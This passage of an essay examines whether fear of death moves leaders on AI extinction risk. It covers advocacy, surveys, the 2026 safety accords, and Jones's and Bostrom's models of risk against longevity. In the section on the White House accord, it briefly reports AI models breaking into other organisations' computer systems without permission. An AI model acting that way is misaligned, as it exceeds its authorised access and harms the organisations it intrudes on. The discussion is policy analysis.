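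The story shows that campaigners can be more timid than the politicians they are trying to persuade. But the official was already worried before the conversation, so plain talk did not cause his concern. He also spoke of people in general and, in Soares's telling, said nothing about himself or his family.

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, offers the book's endorsements as further evidence. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who wrote the qualified statement, remained sceptical that AI was heading towards human extinction but wanted precautions against the worst case. Soares acknowledges that most elected officials declined to comment, and that the members of Congress who praised the book in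 private would not do so in public.

Soares had a stake in this account because he was asking readers to preorder the book. He also chose which dinners to describe and can't name most of the people involved. Officials may have told him what he wanted to hear. He reports this objection himself and, to his credit, lists the refusals as well as the praise. Still, officials who agree with him over dinner but won't say so publicly have not changed any policy.

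Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised the drafters to say much more about extinction. The friend, who had helped write the bill, thought a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares thought politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary regulation of a young industry because nobody had told them plainly what it was for. He admits that the veto is consistent with both explanations.

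In a comment on his own article, Soares gave examples of the frank statements he wanted to hear, including "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." That is purely a personal-mortality argument, but he offered it as an example for others to follow and did not report how any official had reacted to it.

### Why leaders resist the argument

The most common response is disbelief. On his podcast, Senator Ted Cruz asked Musk how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". Soares considered the conversation somewhat dismissive. People can doubt the argument without being defensive, since no superintelligent AI has ever existed and the argument depends on predicting how one would behave. A critic of Yudkowsky's TIME article put the risk at about 1% and thought that, at that level, a worldwide halt would do more harm than good. Soares suggests asking doubters what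 they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't. Their concern is a good reason to take the question seriously, but experts who agree that the danger is real disagree widely about its size.

Some people accept the danger and give up. One reader of the TIME article reasoned that if safety required a thirty-year delay, and that was impossible, people "might as well play with AGI while we can". Fear-appeal researchers would say that the message had failed to establish efficacy. Yudkowsky replies that governments can find and count the large computer clusters that AI needs. But he also describes a remedy so demanding that its success would feel like a miracle, and that is unlikely to encourage a hesitant minister.

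Others suspect that warnings serve the companies. JD Vance argued that AI regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents" and keep out new firms. The suspicion has some basis, since Musk called for a pause in the same month he incorporated a competitor. It is harder to apply to Yudkowsky, who wants to shut down every company's largest projects. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the AI company Anthropic warned prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The leaked prospectus containing that warning also set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. In November, according to the Associated Press, the company completed the largest initial public offering on record, so investors evidently treated extinction as one risk among many.

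The fear that a rival will build AI anyway is probably the hardest to answer. In 2025, after Vance had read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might escape control, an interviewer asked him whether the American government could pause if something went wrong. He said he didn't know. If America paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" Americans might then, he suggested, be enslaved by AI under Chinese control. Vance clearly knew the argument about loss of control and took it seriously enough to be uncertain, but his fear of China gave him a reason not to pause.

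Yudkowsky answers that China's leaders would die too, so they should want the same halt. They would have to believe this, and each side would need to check that the other was complying. One supporter of the TIME article proposed a conditional pledge, under which companies and countries promise to stop only if enough of the others do. This would remove the fear of stopping alone and let a leader who privately wanted a halt say so at little risk, but it would not show whether a secret laboratory was still at work.

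### Briefings and experiments with legislators

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, has tried frank talk on a larger scale. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez wrote in May 2025 that the group had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, including members of the devolved legislatures, since late 2024. That December the Guardian reported that more than 100 parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, had signed the group's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

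A hundred signatures is an achievement for a small organisation, though the two houses at Westminster alone have nearly 1,500 members. The signatures don't show what persuaded the legislators. The statement mentions experts' warnings about extinction, but it also says that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and it doesn't mention the signatories' own lives. Legislators who were already worried may have been more likely to accept a meeting. Nobody briefed a comparable group on jobs or cyberattacks instead to see how many would sign.

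In a randomised experiment published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story and others offered expert information, and the researchers also varied whether the subject was ethics or the economy. They measured whether recipients followed links or registered for an online seminar. Stories worked about as well as expert information, and emails about ethics worked about as well as those about the economy.

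That suggests campaigners can interest legislators in a technical subject without a technical presentation. But clicking on a link is weak evidence of how a legislator would vote, and in many offices a staff member probably did the clicking. The experiment also compared ethical and economic appeals, so it can't show whether legislators would respond to a threat to their own lives.

### Testing messages on the public

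Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared messages about extinction with messages about nearer harms. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 short messages on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw a given message three or four times on average, usually alongside different ones.

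Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked worst or second-worst among most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed them fourth of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

This method shows which messages people prefer but doesn't measure how much any message influences them. Even if all 18 would have led people to sign a petition, one would still have come last, and nobody had to sign anything. Trippenbach and colleagues were also campaigners looking for an effective message, though this gives them no obvious reason to want messages about extinction to do badly.

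Their explanation is weaker than their result. They argue that people reject talk of extinction because reminders of death make them defensive, but the best-known experiment behind that theory failed in the large replication of 2022. They also say people respond poorly to dangers they can't relate to themselves, but the self-reference effect they cite is mainly a finding about memory. Respondents may simply have thought losing a job was more likely than the end of the world.

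They see *The Day After* as a possible objection and reply that the film succeeded because people in 1983 remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. Surveys taken around the broadcast found little change in opinions on nuclear policy, so the film may have been less successful than they think.

Messages about extinction did better in a larger set of experiments, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025. They showed headlines to more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. Together, the two studies suggest that people can be made to worry about extinction, but that it isn't what they most want politicians to deal with.

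Neither study isolates the effect of the threat to the hearer's own life, because existential risk threatens everyone else too. Fear for children was strong in the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues held, but it concerned teenagers who had killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots, not extinction. A better test would describe the same AI catastrophe to everyone and vary only whether the message mentioned humanity, the reader or the reader's children. Researchers could then try it on officials, whose priorities may differ from the public's.

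### What governments said in autumn 2026

President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The signatories included Musk for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and give oversight to an independent committee of its board.

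The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems in unintended ways. A biological attack could kill a president, but the accord treats it as a security matter. The concern about break-ins came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. These failures are a more obvious cause of the accord than any argument about death.

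The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. He backed the rapid construction of data centres on the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes Vance praising the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start". Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The accord does not require a company to stop building a dangerous model, even if an auditor finds one.

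On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, came closest to Yudkowsky's concern on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives his central principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". His other main concern was security, because investigators suspected that AI tools had enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He also said that AI could create jobs. The announcement does not mention death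 or extinction.

Two days before this speech, Burnham had asked Amodei and Hassabis how worried they were and what governments should do. The day before the speech, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to him that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods. Burnham's warning closely follows his advisers', so they probably influenced it. Their argument, as reported, was about control over a technology and didn't appeal to his own mortality.

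Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and said that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". Its four principles are that people should be able to detect and correct misbehaving AI, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good. He did not propose a halt. Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before a British law on AI, which will delay the binding rules sought by the parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement.

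As in the Cold War records, the absence of any mention of death is only weak evidence about leaders' private fears. It is better evidence about what other governments will negotiate over. Officials can write rules about audits, break-ins and human control, and diplomats can negotiate the wording. A prime minister's fear for his children might make him work harder on such rules, but it wouldn't help him decide what to put in them.

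### Executives and their shelters

Some of the people who build AI have also prepared for disaster. Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land he could fly to in Big Sur, on the Californian coast. His fears included a synthetic virus, nuclear war and an AI that attacked people. In the same magazine the next year, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, guessed, judging by his friends, that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some kind of refuge.

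Wired reported in 2023 that Zuckerberg was building an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet, with its own energy and food supplies, on his estate in Hawaii. Zuckerberg has compared it to a basement. It might be useful in a hurricane, and nobody has shown that he built it out of fear of AI. Rich people bought shelters against nuclear war and epidemics long before they worried about superintelligence.

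In her 2025 book, *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao reports that OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told colleagues in 2023 that they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing AGI. He expected governments to want the technology so badly that its inventors would need protection from other people, but he still expected to release it.

Altman doesn't think a shelter would protect him from AI. In 2023, he told an interviewer that none of his preparations would help "if AGI goes wrong". Hassabis had made a similar point to Musk about Mars in 2012. The earlier example of the treaty and the shelter implies that someone who believes this should be keener than most to prevent the disaster. Altman says he is keen to prevent it, and he has continued to build more powerful AI.

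## 2023 to 2026: Personal mortality as a reason to build AI sooner

People who believe that AI might kill them can still want it soon, because without it they will die anyway. If a superintelligent AI could cure diseases and reverse ageing, a 75-year-old leader might gain more from the chance of a cure than from avoiding the risk of catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares tell leaders to stop AI because it would kill them, but the same fear of death could lead them to build it sooner. The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have calculated how much risk this reasoning could justify, though neither was writing about what politicians want for themselves.

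### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that makes people much richer but might kill them all. In his first model, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a fixed yearly risk of extinction. To weigh the extra consumption against that risk, he needs a dollar value for life. Economists often value the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at around $10 million. That is $250,000 for each remaining year, about six times what the average American consumes in a year.

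A 1% risk of extinction is then as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption, so 10% growth is worth the risk. A 2% risk is as bad as losing 12%, so the society should switch the AI off at once. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up".

Even at a 1% annual risk, people would eventually stop running the AI, because life becomes more valuable to them as they grow richer. When they stop depends on gamma, which measures how quickly the satisfaction from extra money declines. If gamma is 1, each doubling of income adds the same satisfaction, and people should run the AI for 40 years, growing 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If gamma is 2, satisfaction has a ceiling however rich people become, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

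In Jones's second model, people face the risk once, when they adopt the AI, and the AI may also lower the ordinary death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%. That would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

| Gamma | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth, same death rate | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
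|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When gamma is 2 or 3, longer life justifies far more risk than wealth does. Jones discounts future years by 1% a year, so a life with a 1% annual chance of death is worth 1/(1% + 1%), or 50 discounted years. Halving the chance of death raises that to 1/(1% + 0.5%), or about 67. Risking the 50 years to gain the 67 makes sense at any risk below 25%, even if nobody gets richer. Infinite wealth raises that limit by only two to five percentage points.

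Jones notes that rich people would be less willing than poor people to gamble their lives for higher consumption. Heads of government and of AI companies are mostly rich, so the promise of growth should not tempt them personally, but the prospect of a longer life might, because they can't yet buy one.

He also lists factors he left out, including spending on safety, which could lower the risk and might make it better to wait. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, added pauses to the model and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, found cases where pausing was best. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that a planner with a realistic dislike of risk would pay to reduce even a small chance of extinction. This is compatible with Jones, because a society can be willing to accept a risk and still want to reduce it first.

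### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make the danger from AI widely known, so his later argument for moving fairly quickly surprised some readers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that everyone now alive will die too unless something changes.

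His simplest case compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years on average. Launching would then raise life expectancy if the chance of extinction were below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

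Bostrom then considers delaying launch while researchers make AI safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best delay is eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years, or about four if researchers halve the risk every year. If they make no progress, the best choice is to launch immediately at a risk of 80% or even 95%, because waiting would not reduce the risk, but at 99% it is never to launch. Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace.

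He thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built a system with general intelligence and before they release it widely. Researchers could then test the real system and use it in their work, so each month of pausing would improve safety more than it would have earlier. In most of his scenarios, this pause lasts between a few months and a few years. If doctors found an effective treatment for ageing without superintelligence, fewer people would die during the wait, and the best delay could be much longer.

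He also warns that a badly run pause could drive AI development underground or into military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He is most comfortable with a leading company using its lead to pause for no longer than its rivals take to catch up.

In one version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the version on the forum LessWrong, he calls this only "plausible". In both, he counts only people alive today and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

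### When a year's delay pays

Bostrom averages over everyone alive, but the same reasoning gives a simple rule for one person. Suppose launching AI now has a chance p of killing everyone, and launching it next year has a smaller chance q. Suppose also that the person has a chance m of dying from something else in the meantime, and that a successful launch would quickly end such deaths.

If the launch happens now, the person survives with probability 1 − p. If it happens next year, they must survive both the year and the launch, which has probability (1 − m)(1 − q). Waiting gives them a better chance when p − q is greater than m(1 − q), and m(1 − q) is close to m unless catastrophe is very likely. So a year's delay improves the person's chance of survival when it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than roughly their chance of dying that year.

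That chance rises steeply with age. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* gives American death rates for 2023. The last column of the table below shows the result of applying the exact rule to a starting risk of 20%.

| Person | Chance of dying within a year | Fall in AI risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 40 | 0.16% | 0.13 points |
| Man aged 40 | 0.31% | 0.25 points |
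| Woman aged 75 | 2.4% | 2.0 points |
| Man aged 75 | 3.4% | 2.8 points |

If a year of safety work would lower the risk from 20% to 19%, waiting would raise the 40-year-old man's chance of survival from 80% to 80.7% but lower the 75-year-old man's from 80% to 78.3%. The younger man should therefore want to wait, and the older man should want to launch now. A president with good doctors probably has better odds than the average man of 75, but the contrast with the younger man would remain.

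Over many years, the two men's interests diverge much further. If safety work removed one percentage point of risk every year, the younger man would do best to wait 19 years, until the risk was down to 1%. That would give him an 89% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 13% for the older man.

The life table also shows a weakness in Bostrom's assumption that everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which is one divided by their 40 remaining years. A 40-year-old American man has about 39 years left on average, but his chance of dying this year is only an eighth of Bostrom's figure, because the risk rises with age. Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or only about 0.8% of the world's population.

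With 0.8% in his formula, the best delay for a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year is about eleven years instead of eight months. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because people now alive would become more likely to die as they aged. His case for haste therefore applies much better to old people than to humanity as a whole.

### Grandchildren, late cures and other people's lives

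An older leader may care about more than his own survival. Bostrom accepts that a grandparent might prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake, but he thinks this roughly cancels out, since young people also want their parents to live. But it doesn't cancel out for an individual old leader with no living parents. In the example above, waiting a year would lower the 75-year-old man's chance of survival by 1.7 percentage points and raise a ten-year-old boy's by one. If the man had two grandsons of that age and valued each of their lives as much as his own, he would wait.

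Later generations are a stronger reason for delay, because extinction would prevent them from living. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several commenters objected that people now alive do care about the future of humanity. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant ones, and that he would not call his perspective the correct one. His description of governments is fair, but it is possible to care less about future people and still care whether any will exist.

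The cure may also come too late or not at all. Bostrom himself expects new medicines to need long trials before they save many lives. If treatments took ten years to arrive after a successful launch, a 75-year-old man would have only a 57% chance of living to receive them. If AI did nothing to extend his life, launching it would only add to his risk of death.

Doubting that AI would extend life isn't enough to refute the argument, because the possible gain is so large. An American man of 75 has about eleven years left. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that AI would double that, he should accept an extinction risk of up to 9%. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that it would give him 1,400 years, he should accept up to 92%. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether he values 1,400 years more than a hundred times as much as eleven.

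Most people probably value extra years of life less than the years they already expect. Bostrom observes that few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. If a leader thought success only 25% better than living out an ordinary life, the largest acceptable risk would be 20%. When Bostrom assumed that people value extra years less, the best delays lengthened only modestly. In one case with a 50% starting risk, the delay grew from 6.7 years to 8.4. But he took the size of this discount from health economics, where people choose between lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows how they would value centuries.

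Bostrom rejects the view that a life is more or less complete at about 70 and that later years add little. A 75-year-old who believed this would have little reason to want AI sooner. He rejects it partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, so they evidently still valued their time.

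The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A patient who chooses an operation risks only their own life, whereas a leader who launches AI risks everyone's. If the 75-year-old in the example launches now, he gains 1.7 points of survival and the 40-year-old loses 0.7. At the world's current death rate, people as a whole would also do slightly better to wait. One LessWrong commenter compared the paper's ethics to those of someone willing to kill others to live. That is unfair to Bostrom, who counts everybody alive equally, but it would reasonably describe a leader who followed the rule for his own benefit.

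### Do leaders think this way?

Executives do talk about curing disease. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Bostrom cites, Dario Amodei suggested that AI might eliminate most cancers and double the human lifespan. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that his father had died of an illness that became curable a few years later. This is a personal reason to want medical progress, though his company also has commercial reasons to move fast. SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* describes Jones watching developers and investors such as Sam Altman struggle with the trade-off, but it does not describe any of them fearing their own old age.

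The rule suggests self-preservation poorly explains these executives' haste. Amodei and Altman are in their early forties, when an American man's chance of dying in a given year is about 0.3%. If they cared only about living as long as possible, they should welcome any delay that lowered the risk by more than that per year. They might still hurry if they thought a pause would achieve nothing or a less careful rival would launch first.

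Concern for one's own survival can also lead people to oppose building AI sooner. Haggstrom writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58 and that Amodei's race towards superintelligence puts at risk, among other things, his chances of reaching 65. He calls the case for speed that he sees in both Bostrom's and Amodei's papers "abhorrent". Someone his age who wants AI sooner could value their own life as much as he values his and still disagree with him about how dangerous AI is.

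The best-known evidence about heads of state is a conversation between Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin that a microphone picked up by accident on 3 September 2025, as they walked to a military parade in Beijing. Chinese state television carried it live. Both men were 72. According to To Vima's *Xi and Putin caught on video discussing immortality* (2025), Xi said that "these days at 70 you are still a child". Putin answered through a translator that repeated organ transplants could make people younger and perhaps even immortal. Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) reports that Xi spoke of people soon living to 150, and adds that transplants probably would not make this possible, because ageing affects the whole body.

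The exchange is good evidence that both men had thought about living much longer, since neither meant his remarks for the public. Putin later confirmed the exchange, according to Al Jazeera's *Putin and Xi caught on hot mic talking about living to 150* (2025). But Troianovski and Buckley call it small talk in *In a hot mic moment, Xi and Putin muse about organ transplants*, and none of the reported remarks concerns AI. In 2017, eight years before the exchange, China had announced a plan to lead the world in AI, and it had economic and military reasons for the plan. Comparing the AI policies of old and young leaders would not settle whether concern about mortality affects those policies either, for the same reasons that the link between leaders' age and military disputes is hard to interpret.

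If Putin meant what he said about transplants, he had less reason to hurry AI. He would believe that surgeons could keep him alive and that his chance of dying in any given year was low, so he could wait for a safer launch.
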